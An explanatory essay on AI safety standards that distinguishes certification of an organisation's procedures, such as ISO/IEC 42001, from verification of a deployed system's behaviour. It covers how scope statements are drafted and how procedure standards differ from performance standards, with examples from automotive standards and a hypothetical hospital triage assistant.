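# AI safety standards: specifying procedures and verifying deployed behaviour

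## What does it mean to say that an AI system meets a standard?

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, methods or guidance for a product, service or activity. Many international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and national bodies publish others. Most standards are voluntary, although a law or contract can make one binding. Customers often want proof that a supplier follows them.

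Some AI standards set requirements for the system itself, such as how transparent it must be. Many others set requirements for the people and organisations behind it, such as how they assess risks, train and test models, keep records and assign responsibility. A company can therefore truthfully claim to meet an AI standard even if nobody has checked how its AI system behaves with real users. To judge how much such a claim shows about the system's behaviour, anyone who buys, regulates or relies on AI first needs to know whether it is the system or the company that meets the standard, and what the standard requires.

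### Requirements, objects and certificates

The basic unit of a standard is the requirement. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), defines it broadly as a "need or expectation that is stated". A requirement can be general ("the organisation shall assess the risks of its AI systems") or detailed ("the system shall reply within two seconds"). Conformity assessment is the demonstration that something fulfils the requirements that apply to it. The standard doesn't define conformity itself, but the word ordinarily means that the requirements are actually fulfilled.

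The thing said to meet a standard is the object of conformity. It can be a product, a process, a service, a set of data, a design, a person or an organisation, and the phrase "conforms to the standard" has no definite meaning until the reader knows which of these is the object. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a final draft of guidance for people who write standards, advises that a document's scope should specify the object "either explicitly or implicitly", so readers sometimes have to infer it.

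Assessors can check an object in several ways. In testing, they follow a set procedure to determine one or more of its characteristics. In an audit, they gather relevant information and evaluate it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements; audits can cover management systems and processes as well as products and services. Someone then reviews the findings, decides whether the object fulfils the requirements, and issues a statement of conformity if it does. ISO/IEC 17000 calls the statement a declaration if the object's provider issues it; if an independent third party does, the process is certification and the resulting document is a certificate. In surveillance, assessors repeat their checks afterwards to keep the statement valid.

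Everyday usage is looser than the ISO/IEC definitions, under which a developer that tests its own model against a standard performs conformity assessment but not certification. Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), for example, write in *Standardizing Intelligence* that conformity assessment is often formally known as certification.

Certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means that a third party attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. BSI (2025), the British certification company, announced in November 2025 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The accreditation covers BSI's work as a certifier, and the certificates BSI issues under it cover its clients' management systems, so neither covers an AI product.

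### Four kinds of standard

Imperial and colleagues divide standards into those that specify characteristics of products and those that govern processes and services. This division is too coarse for AI, because standards for running a company, building software and measuring a model are all "non-product" standards but support quite different conclusions.

- A management system standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles, objectives and review cycles. ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, is the main AI example.
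- A development process standard describes the activities through which people design, build, maintain and retire a system. ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle processes of AI systems, belongs here.
- A test method standard fixes how to measure a property, so that different laboratories can produce comparable results. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, give the example of ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers methods for assessing how well machine-learning models sort items into classes. A method need not come with a pass mark.
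- A product standard contains requirements on what the system itself does. The example from Agarwal and Nene is IEEE 7001, which establishes measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Transparency is only one property, of course, and a highly transparent system can still give dangerous advice.

Standards for management systems, development processes and test methods are all procedure standards, because their requirements apply to people and organisations. A behaviour requirement applies to the system, and it needs a condition and a limit that someone can check. One document may contain both kinds of requirement, which is why ISO/IEC drafting guidance has separate categories for requirements on the object, methods such as tests, and rules for operating an assessment scheme.

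Under ISO/IEC 42001, the object being assessed can be far removed from any particular product. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that the object is the management system, and that the "organisation" running it can be a single department of a larger company. It also states that a new business may seek certification before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of its procedures, policies and governance structures. This is the consortium's interpretation, not the text of the standard, but if it is right, a company could hold a valid certificate before its product has any users.

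### A triage assistant and three claims about it

A hypothetical hospital offers patients a chat assistant that asks about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, come to the emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. The assistant combines a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) with written instructions, safety filters and a tool that looks up the hospital's guidelines. It handles 200,000 conversations a day. Its maker has a certificate showing that the maker's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The maker also has a report from an independent laboratory, which tested one version of the assistant on a set of scripted patient conversations and found that it reached the agreed pass mark.

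Three claims are involved, each about a different thing, but a hospital manager who reads both documents might conclude that the assistant is safe.

"The maker followed the procedure" is a claim about an organisation. Auditors support it with interviews, records and samples of work.

"The tested version passed" is a claim about an assessed configuration, which is the exact model, instructions, tools, filters and settings that the laboratory tested. A set of scores supports this claim.

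"The running assistant behaves safely" is a claim about the running system, meaning the combination of model, instructions, tools, filters and serving software that patients are using at a given moment. Deployed behaviour is what that system does under real conditions of use, and neither document includes observations of it.

Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. A maker can follow every procedure and still build an assistant that fails the laboratory's test, and a careless maker can submit a version that passes. A maker can also have a version pass and then replace it the following Monday, for good reasons and in line with its own change procedure, so that the report describes an assistant that no patient uses. Small differences matter at this volume, because an error that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would occur about 20 times a day.

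A behaviour requirement for the assistant might be that when a user reports chest pain together with shortness of breath, the next reply must tell the user to call an ambulance, with no more than one omission per 10,000 such conversations. An assessor can check this requirement against the running system. A requirement that the maker have a process for managing clinical risk is also sensible, but an assessor checks it by examining the maker.

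### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it suits its intended use. Suppose the triage assistant's specification lists 40 emergency symptoms, and the assistant recognises every one when a tester types it in. The assistant has passed verification, but it could still fail validation, because patients may write "a tight band round my ribs" where the list has "chest pain", or because the specification doesn't cover small children.

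Conformity assessors use "verification" and "validation" in a slightly different sense. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirmation of truthfulness, which can apply to claims about past events or results already obtained. It defines validation as confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use, which can apply to claims about the future. Under these definitions, a laboratory's score from last spring can be verified, but the claim that the assistant will advise patients well next winter can only be confirmed as plausible.

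### The rule on marks

Certification bodies already have a rule against confusing a well-managed company with a good product. A mark of conformity is a protected logo or symbol that can apply to a product, a service, a person, a process or a management system (ISO/IEC, 2021). Someone who sees only the logo may well guess wrong about which of these was certified.

The rule is in clause 8.3.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, the current edition of the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems. In the condensed wording of *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of slides from the accreditation body IAS, a management system mark may not go on a product or its packaging, or appear "in any other way that may be interpreted as denoting product conformity". European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* (2024) quotes another part of the clause word for word: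 the mark and its accompanying text must leave no ambiguity "as to what has been certified". India's national standards body applies the same rule to its own licensees, barring the mark from products and requiring licensees to make clear that the licence applies only to the management system (BIS, 2020).

A written statement may appear in some places where a certification mark may not. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) bars the mark from tomato cans and milk bottles, but allows a statement on a bottle if it refers to the management system and not to the milk. The statement has to identify the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier. Clause 8.3.2 also bars these marks from laboratory reports, and SAC (2026), Singapore's accreditation council, repeats the ban for the test reports it accredits. The triage assistant's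 maker therefore cannot put its management system certifier's mark on its test report.

The rule also applies to software. As IAS summarises clause 8.3.4, certified clients may not refer to their certification in a way that implies that the certifier has certified a product, a service or a process. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42006, is the AI-specific supplement that binds certifiers of AI management systems. It requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services. The maker of an AI system may announce on its website that a named certifier has certified its AI management system, but a badge in the chat window or the phrase "ISO 42001-certified assistant" would break the rule. A product mark needs a separate product certification scheme.

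The certificate must include the client's name and sites, the dates, the edition of the standard, and the scope of activities, products and services. For AI, it must also include the version of the statement of applicability, which is the organisation's list of the controls it has chosen to apply. It does not have to include a model version, a set of instructions or a test score.

The marks rule establishes that, on the certifiers' own terms, a management system certificate is not a statement that the product conforms to anything. The rule governs labelling, so it is not evidence that good management does nothing for product safety.

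### From procedure to behaviour: five premises

A hospital manager may accept all this and still infer that a maker with sound procedures will probably supply a safe assistant. No accreditation rule forbids that inference, and people make similar ones about restaurants and airlines. The inference from "the maker's procedures conform to the standard" to "the running assistant behaves safely" depends on five premises.

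1. The maker really followed the procedure. Its staff carried out the clinical risk reviews on the assistant itself, and did not merely write a policy that prescribes them.
2. The procedure reliably produces the wanted property. Teams that carry out such reviews, and train and test as the standard prescribes, end up with assistants that send emergencies to the emergency department.
3. The running system matches the assessed configuration. The model, instructions, filters and tools that patients meet today are the ones that the assessors examined.
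4. The conditions of use resemble those of the assessment. Real patients describe their symptoms, and misdescribe them, in roughly the ways that the test conversations anticipated.
5. All of this stays true over time, through model updates, staff changes, new guidelines and a flu season.

With the test report, the manager no longer needs premise 2 for the property tested, because the test measures that property directly. It doesn't matter how the maker arrived at a version that recognises heart attacks, as long as the test measured what it was meant to measure. The manager still needs premises 3, 4 and 5 to conclude that the version patients use has the same property as the version the laboratory tested.

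The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of the first premise, and 90 per cent confident of each later one assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 59 per cent confident that all five hold (0.9⁵). The assistant might be safe even if a premise fails, because its maker may have been lucky or taken precautions that no standard requires. The manager would then need evidence other than the certificate to know that the assistant was safe.

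## How are the scope statements of technical standards written?

In ISO and IEC standards, Clause 1 is the scope statement, which defines what the standard covers. A reader needs to know this before asking whether a maker followed the standard or whether following it produces a safe system. The scope is usually less than a page long, and catalogues normally show it free of charge, so a hospital manager can read the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 without buying the standard. Committees write scopes under fixed rules, and a reader who knows those rules can learn a good deal from the verb, the noun that follows it and the list of things left out.

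### The drafting rules in Clause 14

The ISO/IEC Directives set the rules for the committees that write ISO and IEC standards. Part 1 covers procedure, such as voting, and Part 2 covers structure and wording. The 2021 edition of Part 2 appears to be current, since the 2026 edition of *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) still refers drafters to it. ISO (2026) told its committees in May 2026 that this edition of Part 1, a single text common to both organisations, would appear on 1 July.

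Under Clause 14 of Part 2, a scope defines the subject of the document and the aspects it covers, and so sets the limits of where the document applies. It should also name subjects that a reader might wrongly think the document covers. The scope must be short, be worded as a series of statements of fact, and contain no requirements. Drafters must also use set forms. "This document specifies" introduces the subject, and "This document is applicable to" or "This document does not apply to" introduces the limits.

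That last rule limits what an auditor can check in a scope. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC Part 2 defines a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", which a user must meet without deviation to claim conformance. Drafters mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", while a statement only conveys information. An auditor therefore cannot check an organisation against a scope sentence such as "This document helps organisations use AI responsibly". An organisation that uses AI irresponsibly can fail the audit only if it has broken a "shall" in a later clause.

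The same edition requires documents to be complete "within the limits specified by their scope". If the scope of a standard on wheelchair ramps mentions only width, the standard is complete even if it contains nothing about slope. Drafters have no duty to cover everything that matters to the user, and the Directives acknowledge that not every characteristic of a subject can or needs to be standardised. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a standard is "complete" or "comprehensive" until they have read its scope in Clause 1.

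Part 2's own scope shows how the rules work. In the 2018 edition, it first states that the document contains principles and rules for the structure and drafting of several kinds of ISO and IEC publication. It then excludes two subjects that a newcomer might well expect a drafting manual to cover, and states where to find the rules for each. Each publisher's house style determines typography and layout, and Part 1 contains the procedures for developing documents. Many standards exclude a subject without stating where it is covered.

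Committees also settle scopes early, before they know all that the work will uncover. Under the 2026 edition of Part 1, a proposal for a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote. If the experts later agree that the scope needs to expand, the committee must confirm the change by another two-thirds majority. ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year. A committee that discovers midway that its subject is wider than expected therefore has good reasons to leave the extra material out. Members may have excluded a hazard only because it fell outside what they had agreed to cover, so its exclusion is not evidence that they considered it small.

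### The object and the verb

The Directives tell drafters how to phrase a scope. The drafting guidance ISO/IEC 17007, whose second edition ISO/IEC published in February 2026, adds that a scope should identify its object of conformity. According to the final draft, a standard would not normally use the term "object of conformity assessment", because the term is a placeholder for whatever the particular standard is about. The reader has to work out the object from the grammar. In "This document specifies requirements for cargo straps", the object is a strap. In "This document specifies requirements for the inspection of cargo straps", the object is an inspection, which can conform to the standard and correctly report that a strap is worn without changing the strap's condition.

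The verb in a scope statement shows what kind of content to expect. A document that "specifies requirements" contains provisions that an assessor can check. One that "gives guidance" mostly contains advice, and one that "describes" or "reviews" something may contain neither. Drafters pay attention to these differences. In ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, the scope of 17007 itself began "This document provides principles and guidance". By the final draft, ISO/IEC had changed this to "specifies principles and gives guidance", which is closer to the set forms in Clause 14.

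The 2024 draft also explains why many standards contain nothing about repeated checks. Its first principle is that a document setting requirements for an object should not also contain the methodology for demonstrating that the object meets them. The document can include a test method, in a separate section, where people need one to get repeatable results. The rules of a certification scheme, rather than the standard, should prescribe who does the checking (the maker, the buyer or an independent body), where the assessor selects samples, what kind of certificate follows, and what surveillance, if any, keeps the certificate valid.

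A standard that lists requirements without dictating the method of proof can serve both a regulator who wants independent certification and a private buyer who accepts the maker's own declaration. The separation also makes contracts clearer, since one document binds the supplier and another binds the assessor. However, someone who wants to know whether anyone will check an AI system again after next month's update probably won't find the answer in the standard. They can't conclude from this omission that nobody will, because the scheme rules may require annual checks or none at all.

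### ISO's limits on legal statements

A committee worried about overconfident readers might want to add a plain disclaimer, but ISO restricts disclaimers about the law. *Guidance on legal statements in ISO standards* (ISO, 2019) lists wordings from real drafts that ISO's editors accept or refuse. The first one refused is "This document is not a substitute for legal requirements." The editors also refuse statements that a standard doesn't conflict with the law, that the law takes precedence, or that users shall or should comply with the law.

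ISO doesn't dispute any of these statements. It already assumes that users comply with the law, and says so on a web page that the foreword of every ISO standard refers to. If only some standards repeated this, readers might think that the law mattered less for the others. The same worry applies within a document. In a draft on waste from ships, the committee had told ports in several clauses to take legislation into account, and the editors objected that a reminder in one clause can imply that the law is irrelevant to another.

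The editors also look for wording that narrows who may use a standard. The ISO 15830 series documents the design of a side-impact crash-test dummy, and its drafters described the dummy as suitable and intended for worldwide regulatory use. The editors cut the phrase because it could seem to limit the standard to regulators. They would accept "suitable for example for regulatory use" in a later sentence.

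The Rice Model is a sample standard on rice that ISO gives drafters as a pattern. Its 2016 version required that contaminants in the rice, including traces of pesticide, stay within the legal limits of the importing country. The editors decided that this was a disguised requirement to obey the law, and the 2017 amendment replaced it with a requirement for a procedure to identify those limits. The original requirement applied to the rice itself, so an inspector could have measured the pesticide in a sack and found that the rice failed. Under the amended version, a trader with a procedure for looking up the limits conforms to this provision even if the rice exceeds every one of them.

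The committee could have avoided that shift despite the ban on legal requirements. One of the other wordings ISO lists as acceptable requires the organisation to provide evidence that the rice does not exceed the permitted levels, so the rice would still be assessed. The committee could also have set its own numerical limits. Still, the episode shows how an editorial correction can turn a requirement on a product into a requirement on an organisation, without anyone deciding that focusing on procedures would improve the product.

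These restrictions concern the law. The guidance doesn't forbid a committee to write that its standard sets no limit on errors or doesn't apply to a certain hazard, and Clause 14 encourages such statements where a reader might be misled. The guidance also accepts some safety warnings, including one that makes the user of a document responsible for establishing suitable safety and health practices. A committee that wants to prevent false confidence can therefore state a specific exclusion.

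### Scopes that name a process or a method

The scope statement of ISO/IEC 42001 uses two verbs: the document specifies requirements and provides guidance for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation. Its object is therefore the management system. According to the scope, the document is for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that use AI systems, and is intended to help them develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly.

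The sentence states an aim to help, and the requirements apply to the management system. A hasty reader who notices "AI systems" and "responsibly" will infer that conforming organisations have responsible AI systems. Nothing in the scope excludes the performance of AI products. Certifiers' rules on marks and certificates make this distinction, but a person who reads only Clause 1 has to infer it from the object. Since the confusion is so easy, a sentence such as "This document does not specify performance requirements for AI systems" would have been a good use of Clause 14.

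In management system standards, the word "scope" applies to two texts. The committee writes the scope of the standard, and each organisation that adopts the standard writes a scope for its own management system, stating which activities and departments it includes. The organisation's scope appears on the certificate. The maker of the triage assistant could run a properly certified management system that covers its billing software and leaves out the team that builds the assistant. The manager would have to read both scopes to find this out.

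ISO/IEC TS 4213 has a much shorter scope, with no exclusions. It specifies methodologies for measuring the classification performance of machine-learning models, systems and algorithms. A laboratory can conform to the document while measuring a very poor model, so the words "assessed in accordance with ISO/IEC TS 4213" in a report do not mean that the model did well, though a reader may assume they do. TS stands for Technical Specification, a category that ISO/IEC uses when, for example, a subject is still developing or it is doubtful whether experts have reached consensus.

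CEN/CLC/TR 17894, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, is a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its scope statement describes a review of current methods and practices for assessing conformity in relation to AI, covering products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. It limits the document to the process of assessment and an analysis of gaps. A hasty reader might think from the title that the report contains the criteria by which Europe certifies AI systems. It does not, so a supplier's claim that a chatbot "conforms to TR 17894" would not show that the chatbot had met any such criteria.

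### Two car standards and the gap between them

ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses hazards that arise when those systems malfunction. It excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes the systems' "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

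Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. A loose connection that disables the camera is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 requires the maker to analyse and control such faults. But the car could also hit a white lorry because its software fails to distinguish the lorry from a bright sky, even though every component works as designed. ISO 26262 does not address this second case, which would surprise someone who had read only that the braking system was developed to the international standard for vehicle safety.

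This omission mattered little when most vehicle electronics had simple jobs, such as releasing an airbag at a given deceleration. As carmakers began to rely on cameras, radar and learned software, the omission came to cover a large share of the risk. ISO 21448 was written to address it, and provides an argument framework and guidance for the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification or from the limited performance of parts that are working as built. The standard applies where safety depends on a correct understanding of the surroundings, and it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and activities after the vehicle enters operation.

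ISO 21448 does not apply to the faults that ISO 26262 covers, cybersecurity threats, harm that a sensor causes directly (such as eye damage from a laser), or deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Even together, the two standards do not show that a car is safe from deliberate tampering. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity.

The distinction between faults and performance is especially important for AI. When a language model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the computer has usually carried out every calculation correctly, but the intended function has performed badly. A standard that addressed only malfunctions would exclude most of what people fear from such a system, and the exclusion could be a few words in its scope that a non-specialist would barely notice.

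### Scopes with open statements about what conformity cannot show

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers principles and processes for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, especially vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The vehicle's maker writes the argument, and an assessor checks whether it addresses the topics the standard requires.

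UL 4600 does not set pass/fail criteria for a vehicle's safety performance, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, or define an acceptable level of risk. Road tests with human safety drivers are also outside its scope. An assessor can still find that a safety case does not conform, for instance because it ignores pedestrians at night, but "evaluated to UL 4600" does not mean that the vehicle has passed a driving test. The maker has to justify its own targets, and the quality of the result depends heavily on how demanding those targets are and how critically the assessor reads the argument.

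FIPS 140-3 is a United States government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and protect keys. It specifies security requirements at four levels, and laboratories examine and test the module itself, which makes it much closer to a product standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It includes a caution that conformance is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure, and researchers have found serious flaws in certified cryptographic products.

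A buyer can make two further mistakes with FIPS 140-3. They can treat "validated" as a single grade, when the lowest level requires far less physical protection than the highest. They can also assume that the result for the module applies to the product around it. A messaging program may contain a validated encryption module and still send users' passwords to the wrong address, because only the module was validated.

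UL 4600 and FIPS 140-3 are useful despite these limits. A safety case can expose hazards that a fixed test would miss, and a laboratory that examines a module can detect real weaknesses. Both documents also state their limits, so readers don't have to deduce them as they do with ISO/IEC TS 4213.

### Seven kinds of exclusion

The limits in these documents fall into seven kinds. The table gives an example of each and shows whether the document explicitly excludes the matter or merely has no provision on it. The cargo-strap example comes from a draft on securing loads in aircraft, which ISO reproduces in its guidance.

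| What the standard leaves out | Example | Stated or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system and sets no performance requirements for AI products | Silent |
| Life-cycle stage | UL 4600 does not cover road tests with human safety drivers | Stated |
| Hazard | ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance | Stated |
| Threshold | UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for the vehicle's safety performance | Stated |
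| Operating conditions | The cargo-strap draft specifies how to use restraint straps, and not when | Stated |
| Attackers | ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats | Stated |
| Later changes | The scope of ISO/IEC TS 4213 does not mention changes to a model after someone has measured it | Silent |

One document can leave out several of these at once. An AI test method may cover only one hazard, set no threshold, assume cooperative users and produce a result only for the version tested in the laboratory. Each omission is reasonable by itself, since a method that measures one thing well is more useful than a vague method for measuring everything. But anyone who relies on the result has to supply evidence for each missing part, and when many parts are missing, the standard supports only a small share of the conclusion.

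None of the scopes discussed here clearly states that later changes to the object are excluded. Committees usually assume that the object will stay the same, which is reasonable for a strap or a steel table, but a language model service can change weekly. ETSI TS 104 008 addresses this by specifying continuous assessment. Most standards either leave later changes to the certification scheme, as the drafting guidance recommends, or leave them unaddressed.

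### How to read silence

An explicit exclusion in a scope statement is easy to interpret. If ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, then conformity to it provides no assurance about nominal performance, and a supplier who suggests otherwise is contradicting the text. An omission is harder to interpret. The committee may have thought the limit too obvious to mention, or may never have considered the subject. It may have followed the rule that surveillance and certificates belong in another document. Or the drafters may have covered the subject in a later requirement and left it out of the scope to keep the summary short.

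A standard limits how often a system may give wrong answers only if a clause containing "shall" sets that limit. Without such a clause, a system can conform whatever its error rate, even if the title suggests otherwise. Checking this requires the full text, which the buyer of a certified service often doesn't have. The buyer can instead ask the supplier for the number of the clause that limits, for example, how many emergencies the assistant may miss. The supplier can't answer if there is no such clause.

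A long list of exclusions can mislead readers, who tend to assume that the standard covers whatever the list omits. ISO's editors worried about the same inference in the draft on ships' waste. A scope with eight exclusions may omit a ninth that matters more. Drafters should therefore list the subjects that people are likely to mistake for part of the standard, as Clause 14 calls for, rather than everything the standard doesn't do. Readers should start from the object and the requirements, and treat the exclusions as warnings about the most common errors.

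### A scope for an invented standard on safety training

Suppose that a committee is writing a standard on the safety training of large language models. Safety training is additional training that is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous answers. The body of the invented standard contains requirements for developers. They have to plan the training, select and check the data, record each training run and review the results. It contains no limits on the model's behaviour. An enthusiastic member of the committee drafts the following scope:

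1. This document ensures that large language models are safe.
2. Developers shall apply it to every model before release.
3. It covers all harmful behaviour, including behaviour under attack.
4. Conforming models will remain safe throughout their service life.
5. Certification bodies shall audit developers once a year.
6. This document is intended for regulatory use and is not a substitute for legal requirements.

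"Ensures" in line 1 is not among the set forms, and it predicts a result, whereas a scope should describe the document. "Safe" is also a problem because nobody can verify it objectively, which is why the 2018 Directives prohibit "sufficiently strong" in requirements. The body of the standard contains requirements on training, so the line should read: "This document specifies requirements for planning, carrying out and recording the safety training of large language models."

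The word "shall" makes line 2 a requirement, which a scope may not contain. The line also attempts something that a voluntary standard can't do by itself. Without the requirement, it becomes a factual statement about the standard's users: "It is applicable to organisations that train large language models or continue the training of existing ones."

Line 3 covers a wider range of hazards than the body does. The committee has written provisions on data about medical advice, weapons and self-harm, and has not discussed attackers. The corrected scope should name the three hazards. Many readers would expect safety training to withstand "jailbreaks", which are prompts that users design to defeat it, so the scope also needs an exclusion: "This document does not apply to measures against users who deliberately try to defeat the training."

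Line 4 is a promise about a product's future behaviour. Under the 2018 Directives, a standard can specify a product's lifetime or reliability only if a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. No test could confirm line 4 before the end of the model's service life. The committee can't fix the sentence by softening it to "should remain safe", because recommendations don't belong in a scope either. It has to replace the promise with the limits that the promise concealed. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful output and no method for measuring that rate. It also does not apply to the instructions, filters and tools around the model, or to changes made after safety training.

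Line 5 sets a requirement for certification bodies, but this standard is addressed to developers. Audit frequency belongs in a certification scheme's rules, so the committee deletes the line. If the committee wants annual audits, it can write a separate document for certification bodies.

Line 6 breaks ISO's guidance on legal statements in two ways. "Intended for regulatory use" could seem to exclude private buyers, and the remark about legal requirements is the sentence that ISO's editors refuse. The committee deletes both halves without losing any information about the standard's subject.

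The corrected scope reads:

> This document specifies requirements for planning, carrying out and recording the safety training of large language models. It is applicable to organisations that train such models, or continue training existing ones, to make them less likely to give dangerous medical advice, help with weapons or encourage self-harm. This document does not specify limits on the frequency of harmful output or methods for measuring it. This document does not apply to the instructions, filters and tools that operate alongside a model, measures against users who deliberately try to defeat the training, or changes to a model after its safety training.

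The new version is less attractive as advertising, so some committee members might resist it. The requirements for developers are the same as in the first version, but the new wording changes what a buyer can reasonably conclude. If the maker of the triage assistant claimed to use a model trained under this standard, the hospital manager could see from Clause 1 that the claim concerned the model's training. The manager would then know to ask for measured error rates on medical conversations, a description of the filters and tools, and a record of changes since training ended.

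The corrected scope still doesn't mention language in either the applicability statement or the exclusions, so a developer could conform after training the model to refuse harmful requests only in English. If a third of the hospital's patients write in Polish or Urdu, that omission may matter more to them than any of the three listed exclusions. The committee could require training in every language that the developer offers, or it could state that other languages are excluded. Until it does, the manager has to think to ask about language without help from the scope.

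## Why do AI standards mostly specify procedures?

The invented standard on safety training sets requirements for developers but no limits on what a model does. Many real AI standards are built the same way, although Clause 5.4 of the ISO and IEC drafting rules (Directives, Part 2) calls for requirements to be stated in terms of performance whenever possible. Clause 5.5 allows only requirements that someone can verify. Both rules are easy to follow for a table or a ladder, but they can conflict for an AI system.

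### Tables, pressure vessels and Clause 5.4

In the 2018 edition of Part 2, ISO/IEC explain the performance principle using requirements for a table as an example. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. A performance requirement would state the stability and strength tests the table must pass, leaving the maker free to use three legs or steel ones. The clause also says that committees should usually leave out requirements on the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the final product. A committee that applied this literally to AI would write little about training and much about what the trained system must do.

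The clause allows exceptions for fields where a standard has to refer to the manufacturing process, as with hot rolling, or require inspection of it, as with pressure vessels. It gives no reasons, but the exception for pressure vessels is easy to understand. Testing a vessel until it bursts destroys it, and a gentler test can miss a weld flaw that will grow over years of use, so inspectors check the welding. A committee could argue that AI models need similar treatment, because a test before release can also miss hidden defects. The comparison only helps if people understand how training affects behaviour about as well as engineers understand how welding affects strength.

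Clause 5.4 also warns that committees that specify performance may forget an important feature, and that testing can become "complicated, costly and lengthy". A table has few features to forget, but a chat assistant accepts any question in any wording, so a list of what it must do well will always have gaps.

### What Clause 5.5 lets through

Clause 5.4 is qualified by terms such as "whenever possible" and "usually", but clause 5.5 has no such qualifications: "Only those requirements that can be verified shall be included." It also does not allow a manufacturer's guarantee to replace a verifiable requirement. A committee therefore has to drop any performance requirement it can't find a way to verify.

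Suppose that a committee is considering four requirements for the triage assistant.

| Proposed requirement | What an assessor would need | Result under Clause 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shall give sufficiently safe advice | Agreement on what "sufficiently safe" means | Barred as subjective |
| The assistant shall remain reliable for five years | A quick test that predicts five years of service | Barred unless such a test exists |
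| The assistant shall omit the advice to call an ambulance in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations about chest pain with shortness of breath | Agreed test conversations, a way to grade the replies and tens of thousands of runs | Allowed if the committee can specify the test |
| The maker shall review clinical risks before each release and record the result | The maker's records | Allowed |

The fourth requirement is by far the easiest to agree on. An auditor can check it in an afternoon, every maker can meet it, and it needs no new science. The hospital would learn much more from the third, but the committee would first have to settle which conversations count, who grades the replies and who pays. With a deadline approaching, members may well keep the fourth and postpone the third. If committees make that choice often enough, AI standards end up specifying mostly procedures, even if no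 one rejected Clause 5.4. This explanation is an inference from the wording of the rules, and members may have other motives, such as preferring duties that their own companies already fulfil.

Clause 5.5 can't fully justify the result, however, because it bars vague promises about behaviour, and the third requirement isn't vague. Procedure requirements can also be hard to verify. An auditor can easily confirm that a risk review took place, but it is much harder to confirm that the review was good. A clause that requires an "appropriate" review has the same defect as one that requires "adequate strength".

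### The case for rules on management

Long before AI, governments had to choose whether to order firms to use a particular technology, set a result that firms must achieve, or require firms to plan for and manage their own risks. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named the last approach "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article that drew on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argued that it can be effective where firms differ greatly and results are hard for regulators to measure. A food inspector can't test every sausage for every germ, but can require each factory to identify where contamination might enter and to control those points. Coglianese and Colton Crum extended the argument to AI in 2025, saying that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits.

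AI clearly meets the condition about variety. A general standard might apply to a spam filter, a crane and a triage assistant, and no single error rate suits all of them. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. The same applies to record-keeping, since logs that are good enough for a shop's chatbot would not support a forensic audit of a police system.

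Their white paper also explains that results are hard to measure because the same model can give different outputs for the same input under nominally identical settings. A laboratory can suppress much of this variation in tests by fixing the random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), the hardware and the software versions. But a live service, with many servers and a changing load, often doesn't reproduce those conditions.

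Bisconti and Galisai write that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, often reward surface pattern matching, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Bias and manipulation depend on context, so a single score gives little information about them. With generative systems, harm can arise from combinations of prompts and tools that no fixed list covers. A standard test for such harm has to be precise enough for independent laboratories to get similar results, and flexible enough to cover new attacks. For many systems, assessors can't avoid these problems by inspecting the model instead, because nobody can explain its inner workings well enough to provide an engineering proof of safety.

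These are good reasons to leave universal thresholds out of a general standard, but weaker reasons to think that procedures are enough. If nobody can reliably measure a property, nobody can check whether a procedure has produced it. The food inspector is in a better position because a laboratory can occasionally test a sample from the factory to find out whether the controls work. Management-based regulation of AI needs some equivalent, which is hard to obtain while test methods are immature.

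### The Commission's objections

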